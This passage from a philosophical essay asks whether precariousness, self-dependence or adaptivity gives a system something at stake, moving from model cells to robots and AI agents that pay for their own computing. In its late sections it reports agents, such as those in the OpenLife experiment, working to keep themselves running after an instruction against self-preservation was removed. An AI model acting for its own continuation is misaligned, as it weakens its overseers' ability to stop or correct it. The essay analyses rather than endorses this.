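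Moen's own conclusion gives survival a role. He uses Rand's distinction between the purpose of ethics, which she said was happiness, and its standard, which she said was life. On his reading, happiness makes life worth living, and people should pursue it by following the requirements of life. People tend not to find happiness by chasing pleasant emotions, because what pleases them depends on what they already value. This distinction suits beings who can feel, but it doesn't help with a bacterium, which would have requirements for life but no happiness to pursue.

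### The certainty of death

Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler are most often cited for the idea that a meaningful life requires death. Their arguments concern human lives that never end, so they have little bearing on whether a system must be at risk of ending soon to have something at stake.

*Is Immortality Desirable?* (Pereira 2020) explains that Williams's argument rests on categorical desires, the desires that give people reason to stay alive, which might include wanting to earn a degree. Williams thought that in an endless life a person would eventually run out of such desires, or else change so much that the later desires would hardly be theirs. The result would be tedium. Williams's argument cannot support the argument from risk, because it presupposes that tedium is bad for the immortal person, who must therefore have something at stake. *Death and the Form of Life* (Bowring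 2022) notes that Williams also thought people normally have good reason to want a longer life.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argued that human ways of valuing depend on limited time. People see a life as having stages, and must decide what is worth doing because they cannot do everything. He also thought that ideas such as danger and loss get much of their content from the fact that people die. This last point is closer to the argument from risk, but it is still about how humans think, so it does not carry over to bacteria.

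Jean-Paul Sartre had already questioned the connection between death and limited choice. According to Bowring, he argued that even an immortal being must choose one action over another and cannot go back and choose differently. An immortal who failed to help a friend yesterday could do other things later, but could no longer give that help when it was needed. Some scarcity would therefore remain without death. The philosopher John Martin Fischer, whose views the podcast Mortality Matters discusses, likewise defends immortality against the objection that endless lives would have no shape and no room for friendship or achievement.

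The sense of urgency also depends on what people believe about how long they will live. Kinsella (2010), commenting on Rand's robot, distinguishes being immortal from knowing that one is. An immortal who expected to die at eighty would hurry like anyone else. Only a being with some idea of its own future can feel the pressure of a limited lifetime, so that pressure cannot explain why things matter to a system that has no beliefs about the future, although the risk of termination itself could.

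### Something to do and something to lose

A horse race shows the difference between being at risk and depending on one's own activity. A spectator who has bet on a horse could lose money but cannot affect the result. The jockey of a horse that is certain to win if ridden properly is in no danger of losing, but the win still depends on the riding. Both people care about money or winning before the race begins, and neither the risk nor the dependence explains why.

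The argument from dependence puts an organism in the jockey's position, because it shows that the organism's continued existence depends on what the organism does. The argument requires that the organism be able to fail, but it applies equally to a bacterium in perfect safety and a starving one. If continuing to exist is also good for the organism, self-dependence gives it something at stake. The flame and the cloud are reasons to require some further condition before concluding that continued existence is good for a system.

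The argument from risk shows that a system has an existence to lose if and only if it can end. It does not show that losing that existence would be bad for the system. A vase can be destroyed, for example, but this is not bad for the vase. A being that suffers and cannot die has a great deal at stake, even though it has no existence to lose. A high risk of ending makes a loss more likely and may give other people a reason to act quickly, but only if the system already has something to lose that is worth keeping.

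## Whether the system must register its own condition

The candle flame and the storm cloud both depend on their own activity and can easily end, yet few people think that anything is at stake for them. Neither responds to its own decline. A flame running out of wax burns lower but does nothing to counter the shortage. Di Paolo argued in a 2005 paper that this lack matters because a system needs adaptivity as well as self-production before events can mean anything to it.

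### Why self-production is all or nothing

Maturana and Varela's theory divides events into those that destroy a system's organization and those that do not. Suppose a cell survives an hour in weak poison and then an hour in rich broth. Its organization is intact after each hour, so the theory gives no reason to call one hour better than the other. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, describe this as an all-or-nothing standard, under which anything that leaves the organization intact is good for the organism, or at least not bad.

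Di Paolo's remedy starts from the system's viable region, the range of internal and external conditions in which it can keep going. When an adaptive system is close enough to the edge of this region, it distinguishes changes that move it toward the edge from those that move it away, and acts to weaken or reverse the harmful ones. It can therefore treat the poison as worse than the broth even though neither kills it. Di Paolo wrote that such a system appreciates events in relation to its own death "in a graded and relational manner while it is still alive".

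If he is right, neither kind of precariousness is enough to make events better or worse from the system's own point of view. Self-dependence implies a limit to what the cell can survive, but it doesn't distinguish the broth from the poison, because the cell would end without its own activity in either. Termination risk does come in degrees, since the poison might raise the cell's chance of dying that day from 1% to 5%. But an observer could know about this increase even if nothing in the cell responded to it.

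A change might still be bad for a system that doesn't register it. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) gives the example of radiation, which people cannot sense even at deadly levels. Di Paolo could accept that radiation harms someone who never notices it, because his condition concerns the system's general capacities, not its response to every event. But the example suggests that a system can be worse off without registering it, and someone could then say the same of a cell that registers nothing. This assumes that continuing to exist is good for the cell, and adaptivity does not settle whether it is.

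Registering a decline is also easy to imitate. A phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low detects a worsening condition and acts before it fails. Di Paolo's account excludes the phone only because he also requires self-production.

### A model cell with better and worse states

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde later built adaptivity into a definition of agency. *Defining Agency* (2009) requires an agent to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, to be a source of its own activity, and to regulate that activity by norms, meaning standards of better and worse. Barandiaran and Egbert designed their model cell to make the condition about norms exact. They thought Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity left it unclear how close to the edge a system has to be and how to measure its tendency to approach the edge.

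The model has two quantities. *A* is the concentration of catalysts, which stands for the cell's whole metabolism, and *F* is the concentration of food. Two units of catalyst turn one unit of food into a third unit of catalyst, the same reaction also runs backward, and catalyst breaks down into waste by itself. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the catalyst changes at the rate

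d*A*/d*t* = 0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*

where the terms stand for production, the backward reaction and breakdown, in that order.

At a food level of 1.4, a cell with more than about 1.76 units of catalyst moves toward a steady level of 7.57 units. A cell with less makes new catalyst too slowly to replace what it loses, and its catalyst declines to zero. Below a food level of about 1.1, the catalyst declines to zero however much the cell starts with. These limits follow from the reaction rates and were not written into the model as conditions for death.

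Barandiaran and Egbert use the limits to divide the cell's possible states into regions:

| Region | If the food level stays the same | If the food level rises |
|---|---|---|
| Viable | The cell survives | The cell survives |
| Precarious | The cell dies | The cell can survive |
| Terminal | The cell dies | The cell dies anyway |

The terminal region exists because food enters a cell at a limited rate, for instance because a membrane lets in only so much at a time. A cell with very little catalyst may run out of it before enough food arrives.

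Within the precarious region, some states are worse than others. For each state, Barandiaran and Egbert work out the minimum rate at which food must increase to bring the cell back to the viable region in time. They call the map of these rates the normative field. It supplies degrees of better and worse, which self-production alone lacks. A cell with little food but plenty of catalyst needs only a slow increase, while a cell short of both needs a fast one.

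A cell follows its norms when the effect of its behavior correlates positively with the field, which here means that it moves toward more food when it needs more. It goes against its norms when the correlation is negative. A cell that moves in the right direction follows its norms even if it moves too slowly to survive.

To apply the test, Barandiaran and Egbert gave the cell a way of swimming modeled on that of *E. coli*. It swims straight ahead while food seems to be increasing and turns in a random direction when food seems to be decreasing. A small random error in its measurements means that it sometimes gets this wrong. They released three cells at different distances from a peak of food:

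- One first drifted slightly away from the food. By the time its catalyst had fallen to about 2, it was moving the right way, but too slowly, and it entered the terminal region and died.
- Another started in the precarious region, turned away from the food at one point, recovered, briefly left the viable region again and finally settled there.
- The remaining cell also survived in the viable region.

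The cell that died was following its norms near the end, so following them does not guarantee survival. The cell that recovered made mistakes along the way, which we could not have identified with an all-or-nothing standard because the cell survived.

### A third use of "precarious"

Barandiaran and Egbert's precarious region matches neither self-dependence nor termination risk. A cell in the viable region depends on its own metabolism just as much as a cell outside it, yet they write that in the viable region "there is nothing that the system has to do", evidently meaning that the cell doesn't have to swim anywhere.

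Being in the precarious region also does not make death likely, as a simpler version of the model shows. In this version, the cell swims directly toward the food and nothing is random. The food level at a distance *x* from the peak is 2e^(−*x*²), and the cell approaches at a speed of 0.1*x*. At a distance of 1, the food level is about 0.74, too low to sustain any cell. If a cell starts there with 8 units of catalyst, the equations imply that its catalyst falls to about 2.3 before it reaches enough food to recover. A cell starting there with 3 units dies on the way, although a faster increase in food could have saved it. Both cells start in the precarious region, but the first is certain to survive and the second is certain to die.

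| Cell | Would end if its metabolism stopped | In the precarious region | Chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1.4, catalyst 7.57, steady surroundings | Yes | No | None |
| Food 0.74, catalyst 8, swimming to the peak | Yes | Yes | None |
| Food 0.74, catalyst 3, swimming to the peak | Yes | Yes | Certain |
| Food 1.4, catalyst 7.57, food about to vanish for good | Yes | No | Certain |

Here, a cell's state at a given moment is "precarious" if the cell would die if its surroundings stayed the same, but could still survive if they improved. Termination risk, by contrast, depends on how the surroundings will probably change and how the cell will respond.

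Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious region further according to the cell's behavior. The cell can swim to safety from the adaptive part but not from the futile part. This division comes much closer to termination risk, but it depends on where the food is and how well the cell swims, not on the metabolism alone. They also write that organisms consist of nested "precarious processes", which sounds like self-dependence again, so readers of the paper have to check which meaning applies in each passage.

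### Sensitivity in the present

The model cell does not register its own condition, at least not in how it steers. Its swimming responds only to changes in food, so it would swim the same way with 2 units of catalyst as with 7. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that it follows its norms blindly. In their model more food is always good, so tracking food is enough. They suggest making the swimming depend on the catalyst too, and report that experimenters have found many species of bacteria that steer partly by their own metabolism.

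*The Challenge of Normativity* turns this admission into a general objection. A norm can apply to a system without influencing it. For a norm to guide behavior, the system must be sensitive, when it acts, to differences between better and worse. Behavior that merely happens to be beneficial, or that is beneficial only because natural selection favored it in the past, does not qualify. The normative field can't influence behavior by itself, because it consists of facts about what would happen under various conditions. Barandiaran and Egbert agree that the field is "virtual" in this sense and has no effect on what the cell does.

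The article compares their model with two others. One is a laboratory system of metal beads in a thin layer of oil. Under a voltage of about 26,000 volts, the beads join into a branching tree in less than a minute. The tree repairs breaks, squeezes around obstacles and moves toward sources of charge, as if it were foraging. It responds more flexibly than many simple models, but it may only be settling into states that dissipate energy faster, and surviving as a side effect. The experimenters also control the voltage and the dish, so it is doubtful that the tree directs its own behavior.

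The other is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system proposed by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Its catalysts produce one another and also molecules that assemble into a shell, which keeps the catalysts from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the system can rebuild itself. This makes it a better candidate for an individual than the tree of beads, but it apparently responds only to falling apart. Unlike the tree, it can't adjust to small differences in its surroundings.

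The article itself proposes that, because no organism could sense everything that affects its survival, it may be enough to follow a simpler quantity, such as food, that usually rises and falls with its chances of survival. The processes by which the system produces itself must direct this behavior, or the guidance will not be the system's own. A bacterium that steers partly by its metabolism seems to come close to meeting this requirement. Natural selection explains how the bacterium acquired the mechanism, but that is no reason to deny that the mechanism responds to the bacterium's current condition.

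### Whether self-maintenance yields norms

Heras-Escribano and colleagues reject any attempt to derive norms from self-maintenance, however sensitive the system is to its own condition. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they argue that norms cannot rest on facts. In their view, someone who says that a bacterium is searching for sugar is making sense of what it does, not reporting a fact beyond its chemistry.

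Heras-Escribano and colleagues also argue that the enactive account leaves no room for error. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil learns to add 2 and does well with numbers below 1,000, but then gives 1,004 as the sum of 1,000 and 2. The pupil insists that the rule hasn't changed. Some rule will always fit the answers a pupil gives, so if following a rule meant acting on one's own interpretation of it, no answer could be wrong. They think that a bacterium responding to sugar in its own way could not be wrong either. They conclude that norms require a community, because people learn from others that what seems right may not be right.

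The objection about error is weak against Barandiaran and Egbert's model. The normative field depends on the cell's chemistry and not on where the cell swims, so a cell that turns away from food it needs has made a mistake by a standard independent of its behavior. Heras-Escribano and colleagues could reply that they also require the cell to be able to realize its mistake, which it cannot do. This condition is demanding, since they say it rules out applying norms to a two-year-old who uses swear words. But a two-year-old can be hurt, so outcomes can be better or worse for someone who doesn't yet follow norms in their sense. The argument is a reason not to call bacteria norm-followers, but it does not show that bacteria have nothing at stake.

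Their claim that norms cannot rest on facts is harder to answer. The normative field specifies how fast food must increase for the cell to survive, but saying that the cell ought to survive is a further step. Barandiaran and Egbert try to take this step by following Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make a thing possible. They draw an analogy with the norm against lying, which they justify by pointing out that language could not work if everyone lied all the time. But this gives a reason to be truthful only to those who have a reason to want language to work. The argument from dependence likewise does not show that what keeps an organism in existence is good for it.

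Enactive replies explain error better than they close this gap. In *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, Mojica argues that an interaction belongs to a self-maintaining system that sets the criteria for judging it, and that this system need not be the agent. An agent can therefore get something wrong by a standard it did not set. This makes error possible, but a failure by another system's standard may be bad for that system and not for the agent.

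Barandiaran extends the normative field from whole organisms to their traits and distinguishes several ways a trait can fail. A trait is subfunctional if it works in the right direction but too slowly, malfunctional if it doesn't work in the right direction, and nonfunctional if it does nothing or has no effect. By this classification, the swimming of the model cell that died was subfunctional at the end.

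Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), derive the standard for a system's success or failure from the way its parts rely on one another. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump at a suitable rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly fails by that standard. They concede that a system's goal can't simply be the state in which it tends to settle, because the main goal of every organism would then be to die, and no system could ever fail.

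They apply the same idea to behavior, where achieving one goal is often a means to another. In their example, a party guest wants ginger ale and finds none in the refrigerator. The guest tries the pantry, then a shop, and finally a café that has some. If every attempt had failed, the guest might have settled for something else that served the same larger purpose, such as feeling at ease. An agent can respond to failure by trying again, changing the means or giving up the goal for another. Barandiaran and Rama use infants to show how the parts can fail to work together. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place will often reach there again after watching someone hide it in another.

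This is a good account of how an agent can treat an outcome as a failure without a community to correct it at every step. But the highest goal in the hierarchy is to maintain the agent's own organized web of habits, and the account does not show that maintaining it is good for the agent. Someone whose whole way of life revolves around drinking might be much better off if it ended.

### Registering a decline without being in danger

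A system can register that its condition is getting worse without being in danger. Suppose the machine that protects a bacterium adds nutrients only after the bacterium's energy stores have dropped a little. The bacterium could register each drop and slow its metabolism to save energy, even though the machine will never let it starve. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity refers to how close a system is to the edge of its viable region, and a system can come quite close with no chance of crossing it. For example, the model cell that starts with 8 units of catalyst loses about 70% of them on its way to the food, but it is certain to survive.

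Responding to a decline usually makes a system safer. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell survived from a wider range of starting conditions when it could swim directly toward food than when it stayed where it was. If a higher risk of ending gave a system more at stake, getting better at monitoring itself would tend to leave it with less at stake. That is hard to reconcile with Di Paolo's view that such monitoring is part of what makes events matter to a system.

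The condition a system registers can also differ from its real risk. A cell that steers only by food will swim toward a rich patch even if the patch contains a poison it cannot detect, and it will register its prospects as improving. People make the opposite mistake when they stand on the glass floor of a tall tower and feel that they are about to fall. Their fear is unpleasant even though the floor is sound.

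## What outside maintenance does to each notion

A machine that tops up a bacterium's broth keeps the bacterium safe but does none of its metabolism. Other kinds of help do some of the system's work as well. Engineered persistence can therefore take two forms:

- **Provisioning** supplies resources that the system still has to use, such as food, electric current or spare parts.
- **Takeover** does the regulating in the system's place, for example by repairing it or by carrying it to a charger.

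These forms of help also differ in how they affect the chances that a system lasts a given period with its own regulation (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). The figures below are again invented.

| Arrangement | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Termination risk | Share due to own activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Provisioning | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Partial takeover | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
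| Full takeover | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

All three kinds of help can lower the risk of ending equally, but only takeover lowers the system's dependence on its own activity, because it lets the system last after its own regulation has stopped. Takeover lowers the risk only if the helper is more reliable than the system was, so a careless operator could make a machine less safe than it was when it regulated itself.

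The figures are the same whether the helper works all the time or acts only if the system fails, like the imaginary cell's standby drip. A low share therefore means that the system could do without its own regulation, which may still be active.

### A fed bacterium and a patient on a ventilator

Microbiologists can keep bacteria in a vessel that takes in fresh nutrients and lets out old broth at the same rate. The bacteria are much less likely to starve there than in a pond, but the supply only provisions their metabolism, so they would still die if their metabolism stopped.

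The same supply counts as takeover when the activity in question is steering. In a well-stirred vessel, no place has more sugar than another, so the stirring does what swimming toward sugar would have done. One therefore has to specify which activity the help replaces before calling it provisioning or takeover.

A bacterium in the vessel still has plenty of exchanges to regulate. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, describe an organism as open to exchanges that help it produce itself and closed to those that threaten it. A steadily fed cell still has to do this sorting itself. If depending on its own activity gives a bacterium something at stake, steady feeding does not reduce that stake.

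Help for patients can take either form. Extra oxygen through a tube in the nose is provisioning, because the patient's own muscles still have to draw it in. A ventilator that sets the timing and volume of every breath takes over from those muscles and from the part of the brain that controls them. If the patient stops trying to breathe, the ventilator continues the breaths, so the share of survival due to the patient's own breathing is close to 0. But the patient's heart still has to pump blood and the cells have to use the oxygen. The patient would die within minutes if all this stopped, so the share due to the body's upkeep as a whole is still close to 1.

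A patient on a ventilator has no less at stake than before. If stakes depended on termination risk, replacing an old ventilator with a more reliable one would reduce what the patient has at stake, which is absurd. Self-dependence gives a better answer if we apply it to the whole body and not just to breathing.

Dependence on one's own activity still doesn't fully explain what a patient has at stake. Doctors can add a dialysis machine for the kidneys and a heart-lung machine for the circulation, and each takes over more of the patient's regulation. Although no machine does the work of the patient's cells, the cells of a permanently unconscious patient depend on their own activity just as much as those of a patient who is awake and in pain. Many people would say that the patient in pain has more at stake, and the two patients differ in what they feel.

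### A vat that has to do the work of a body

The brain in a vat seems to be a case of complete outside maintenance. In the usual story, scientists keep a human brain alive in a tank while a computer sends it the signals a body would have sent, and the brain's experience continues as before. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, asked what the tank would have to do.

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen-derived energy. Each region's needs change from moment to moment with its activity, and local blood flow normally changes to match. A pump that supplied blood at a fixed rate could not meet these changing needs.

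The brain also helps control its own supply. For example, it can raise blood glucose by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline. The vat would need something that responded to such signals. It would also need to supply sensations that changed correctly whenever the brain tried to move. Cosmelli and Thompson doubt that a computer could do this just by stimulating nerve endings. They think the brain would need real sense organs and muscles it could control.

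In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) conclude that a working vat would be a surrogate body, and that it and the brain would regulate each other. They argue from this that consciousness requires a living body. They present the surrogate body as a null hypothesis, the assumption to make until someone shows otherwise.

If they are right, the vat does not remove the brain's self-dependence. If someone cut the connections through which the brain controls its glucose and blood flow, the vat would no longer supply what the brain needed, and the brain would die. Its *p*₀ would be close to 0, as it is for a brain in a skull.

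The argument is less convincing where it moves from a responsive vat to a self-maintaining one. Cosmelli and Thompson say that the support system would most likely have to maintain itself. But a pump could respond to sensors in every blood vessel and still rely on technicians to replace its worn valves. Surgeons already use heart-lung machines that a technician controls, although the patient's own blood vessels still distribute the blood within the brain. Taking over the regulation of a living organ is evidently very hard, but it doesn't follow that the replacement has to be alive.

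Whether the vat's responses count as outside maintenance also depends on where the system ends. They are the system's own regulation if the system includes the vat, but external support if the system is only the brain. Cosmelli and Thompson admit that nobody has a clear way to separate what merely supports consciousness from what constitutes it.

### A robot and its charger

Outsiders can take over a machine's maintenance more easily than a brain's because a machine's needs are simpler. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean looking after its battery, its hardware or what it has learned. The answer affects both how far the agent depends on its own activity and how much it is at risk of ending.

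Suppose a robot drives to a charging point whenever its battery runs low. The building supplies the current, which is provisioning, while the robot regulates its own charging. The robot's running depends entirely on its own behavior over a week, because it would run out of power if it stopped looking for the charger. It doesn't depend on that behavior over the next hour if the battery lasts ten hours. If its operators start recharging it every night, they take over the regulation. The robot will probably run more reliably, and its running will no longer depend on its search for the charger.

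The robot's body does not depend on charging in either arrangement. Like Nave's swingball robot, it needs power to keep operating but not to keep existing. A robot that also replaced its own worn parts would come closer to an organism.

Whether a robot's decisions take account of its battery is a separate matter. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes giving machines something like interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition. Each internal variable, such as charge or temperature, has a preferred range, and the robot's reward falls when a variable leaves its range:

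reward = task reward − λ × penalty for leaving the preferred ranges

The designer chooses λ. If λ is 0, the robot will ignore its battery and work until it stops, although it still depends on charging just as much. If λ is large and the operators replace the battery every night, the robot will keep protecting its charge even though it no longer needs to. The designer can therefore change the robot's motivation without changing what it depends on. Candia-Rivera does not claim that such robots care about anything, and describes the goals of current embodied systems as "externally imposed by design".

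Kiverstein and colleagues discuss letting a robot form habits as another way to give it something of its own to maintain. A habit such as smoking can sustain itself while harming the smoker's body. The brain, muscle and environmental processes behind a habit depend on its regular performance, so the habit may die out if the smoker stops. On this proposal, operators who recharge a robot only supply the energy for its habits, because the robot still has to perform them. However, a robot's learned parameters do not fade by themselves when it stops using them. A designer could make them fade, but this would raise the same doubts as a decay function in a simulated cell.

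### Agents that have to pay for their computing

In several projects from 2026, a software agent stops when it runs out of money. One is the Automaton, an open-source agent template from the Conway project. According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, the Automaton monitors its digital wallet, conserves money when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero.

According to the project's own description, an agent that stops creating value dies, and this is "physics". The website COAI quotes this and replies, "This is not physics." The reply is right about the ending but not about the cost, since computing uses electricity that someone has to pay for. But a program stops at a balance of zero because of a billing rule, which whoever provides the computing could waive, whereas nobody can waive a bacterium's need for energy.

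*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) counts an agent as self-funding if its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs, including computing, storage and failed attempts. This condition concerns who pays, and an agent that meets it can still be at risk of ending. Suppose an agent's balance rises or falls by $1 each day with equal probability. The agent breaks even on average, but its balance is certain to reach zero eventually. If the chance of a rise is 60%, an agent that starts with $10 has about a 1.7% chance of ever running out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also notes that shutting down the computer an agent runs on can disable it, whatever its balance.

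The fullest test so far took place outside a simulation. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents memory, internet access and a starting balance of $600 each, and did not direct their day-to-day behavior. Every call to the underlying language model cost money, and Masumori and colleagues treated an empty account as death.

No agent earned enough to keep going. Masumori and colleagues attribute this both to the agents' limited ability to direct their own work and to the near absence of ways for agents to earn money online. On May 9 they introduced an allowance of $15 a day. In June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, which the paper reports as the first income any agent had earned outside an assigned task. The blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, published under the agent's name as samiopenlife, gives different figures, with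 a budget of $30 a day and $50 earned from a single contract. In both accounts, sami earned far less than it cost to run.

The allowance is provisioning for managing money and takeover for earning it. An agent still has to decide how to use the money, for example whether to save it or wake less often, but it no longer has to earn any. Earning made almost no difference to how long the agents lasted in either period, because they could not earn enough before the allowance and did not need to once they had it.

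The agents' attempts to survive are also weak evidence that survival mattered to them. Their software originally included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues removed it, told the agents that they were artificial life and made other changes during the run. The agents then acted on their own initiative more often, but the researchers say they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the new wording from behavior that emerged by itself. The researchers could also halt any agent, so each agent's risk of termination depended on their decisions as well as its balance.

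### Endings that a designer writes in

Some systems charge an agent amounts that don't correspond to any bill. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), an agent runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. The protocol deducts a payment from the agent's account every cycle and rejects the cycle if the balance falls below a "survival floor". The paper compares the payment to metabolism because the agent doesn't choose to make it, but acknowledges that the agent doesn't yet earn enough to support itself.

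*AI Agent Economics* (2026) does something similar in a simulated society. Each agent has energy that falls every day and with every call to a language model. It rises when the agent completes a task or receives energy from another agent. An agent stops participating when its energy reaches zero.

#### The agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, ran an experiment with a written-in ending to find out whether language could have consequences for the continuing life of an artificial speaker. Their simulated agent's health starts at 350 units and can only fall, and its life ends when its health reaches zero.

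In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a polite or a businesslike request, and the agent chooses one of four actions:

| Action | Base damage from acting | Can win protection |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse silently | 0 | No |
| Refuse and appeal for protection | 0.25 | Yes |
| Answer and appeal for protection | 1.75 | Yes |
| Answer and propose an exchange | 1.75 | Yes |

Each encounter also brings four rounds of ageing, each with a base damage of 1. A partner who decides to protect the agent prevents all the ageing damage in that encounter. The agent becomes more fragile as its health declines, so the same event does nearly twice as much damage near the end of its life as at the start.

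The agent learns from experience which replies win protection from which partners. It then favors the action it expects to leave it with the longest remaining life, measured by how long it would last if it stayed silent and unprotected from then on. In one set of simulated worlds, partners tended to reward replying to a polite request with an appeal and to a businesslike one with an exchange. In another set, partners did the reverse, and the agents learned the reverse habits.

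The rules imply that an agent that always stayed silent would last about 61 encounters. The learning agents all survived the first 60, and the reported gains imply that they lasted about 28 more on average. Agents that took account of who was asking, and how, lasted 1.4 to 1.6 encounters longer, or a little over 5%, than versions that ignored this.

Chen and Chen then took 200 experienced agents from each of two separately formed populations and continued each agent's life under three sets of rules. Under the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. Under the second, the agent suffered damage during each encounter but recovered its earlier health before the next. Under the third, its health never changed.

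Replying as a partner favored raised the chance of protection by about 0.30 under all three rules. When health returned to its earlier level, this reply still helped within the encounter but did not affect the agent's health at the start of the next one. Over 40 encounters, taking account of the partner and the request lengthened survival by about 1.3 encounters in one population and 1.0 in the other, but only when damage accumulated. Chen and Chen conclude that language can affect an agent's future in this way only if bodily consequences persist.

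Part of this result follows from the design, since restoring an agent's health necessarily erases any difference in health. The agents whose damage did not accumulate also had a different goal, which was to collect points for winning protection, minus a penalty for acting. It is therefore not surprising that their choices depended less on their health. The difference was also small, at about 0.016 on a scale where 1 means completely different choices.

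Chen and Chen state several limits. They tested one configuration, with scripted partners and only four possible actions. Health is a single number that always declines, and the agent has an exact model of how damage works. The body is simulated, and the agent does not produce itself or generate its own standards of viability. The agent meets Christov-Moore and colleagues' condition for mortality, that nobody restores it after its death, but only within the simulation.

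### Whether a rule that one edit could delete creates dependence

Chen and Chen call their agent precarious because its condition can deteriorate, its actions affect how fast this happens, and the changes shape its later behavior. This definition combines elements of self-dependence and termination risk with something like adaptivity. Writing an ending into an agent does not give it all three to the same degree.

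| Ending | Creates termination risk | Makes lasting depend on what the system does | Comes from something in the system running down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program stops at step 1,000 | Yes | No | No |
| A program stops when its account is empty | Yes | Yes, if it can earn or save | No |
| A bacterium starves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The risk is real while the rule is in force. If the operators might delete the rule, that possibility counts as one of the agent's protections and lowers the risk.

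Dependence on one's own activity is harder to create. In Chen and Chen's simulation, the agent's behavior greatly affects how long it lasts, so the share due to its own activity can be high. But no part of the program that runs the agent wears out as the health variable falls, so a high share does not establish self-dependence, as with the warehouse robot.

The result depends entirely on the rule for when partners protect the agent. If they protected it even when it refused silently, a silent agent would suffer no damage from acting or ageing and would last forever. This would be full takeover, and the agent would lose both its termination risk and its reason to speak.

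The ease of the edit matters less than whether the system would remain if someone removed the ending. A programmer could also change one rule in the Game of Life so that gliders no longer broke up in collisions, but then there might well be no gliders at all. Chen and Chen's agent would go on choosing among its four actions if its health could never reach zero, but nobody could remove a bacterium's need for energy and leave its metabolism as it was.

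Some of the ways organisms die could also be removed, such as regulated cell death. But a cell that could no longer take itself apart would still starve without food, so it would still depend on its own activity. If an agent ends only because of a rule that could be deleted, it has no such dependence.

### Evolution also sets conditions from outside

A defender of these agents can reply that organisms did not choose their conditions either. Natural selection shaped the bacterium's need for sugar, and its surroundings determine how much it finds. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an external agent gives algorithms their targets. But if getting its conditions from outside disqualifies the algorithm, it seems to disqualify the bacterium as well.

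The reply is right about origins. A machine whose parts wore out unless it renewed them would depend on its own activity, even if a designer had planned every part. The distinction depends on what makes the condition hold now. A bacterium without energy dies because its own structure breaks down, whatever the history of that structure, while a software agent with an empty account stops because someone else's system cuts it off.

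Rafiee and Sutton make a related distinction between an agent that evaluates its own behavior and one whose standards of success come from itself. A machine that learns from rewards evaluates its own behavior, but its designers usually choose the rewards. Chen and Chen's agent evaluates its actions by its remaining life because they wrote that measure into it. If they had reversed the measure's sign, the agent would have pursued a shorter life.

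Outside rules can threaten organisms too. A dairy farmer may send a cow to slaughter when her milk yield falls below a certain level. The farmer's rule makes her survival depend on her yield, much as an agent's running depends on its balance. But she could suffer or starve before the farmer adopted the rule, and still could if the farmer dropped it, so the rule is not what gives her something at stake. A rule that switches off an agent at a zero balance can likewise threaten whatever the agent already has at stake, but it does not explain why being switched off would be bad for the agent.

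## What resetting and copying do to each notion

When an agent stops at a zero balance, its running process ends, but its stored state often remains in a saved file from which the agent can start again. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of ways to identify software agents, makes a similar distinction between a trained model and its executions. The model includes its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and stays the same until someone retrains it. An execution is a short-lived run of the model on a particular machine, and thousands of executions may run at once from the same configuration.

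A model's weights and a single run of the model can have very different termination risks. Suppose a company keeps three copies of the weights in separate buildings. Each copy has an independent 1% chance of being lost within a year, and nobody replaces lost copies. The chance of losing all three in a year is one in a million. A run that answers a single question may last only a few seconds, so its chance of ending within the day is close to 1.

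In an ordinary deployment, neither the run nor the stored state has much self-dependence. The run stops if its computation stops, but Nave finds this trivial dependence in every process, and the run does nothing to maintain the hardware it needs. The stored state needs no activity of its own and lasts by inertia, as Jonas said a stone does, until the disk wears out or someone moves the file to a new disk.

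People also disagree about whether an instance of activity or the lasting model would have a mind, if either did. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares views on which the mind would begin and end with the instance to a view that places it in the model.

### Four arrangements compared

A stored state affects a run and its ending differently depending on whether operators keep it without using it, restart from it after a failure, return to it on a schedule, or keep it after they stop running the model.

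| Arrangement | Run's dependence on its own activity | Chance that the run ends | Finality of the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused backup | Unchanged | Unchanged | Another run could follow, but none does |
| Restoration after failure | Unchanged | Unchanged | Another run follows from the last saved state |
| Reset at a fixed time | Unchanged until the reset | Certain by the time of the reset | Another run follows from the starting state |
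| Retired model, parameters kept | None, if nobody runs the model | Already ended | Another run could follow while someone keeps the parameters |

#### An unused backup

In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) asks whether saving the state of an AI system that imitates a particular person makes the system less like an individual. An early version of the argument held that it does. Brunet now accepts that a saved state cannot make a difference if nobody ever uses it and the system doesn't know about it, because it doesn't change what the system does.

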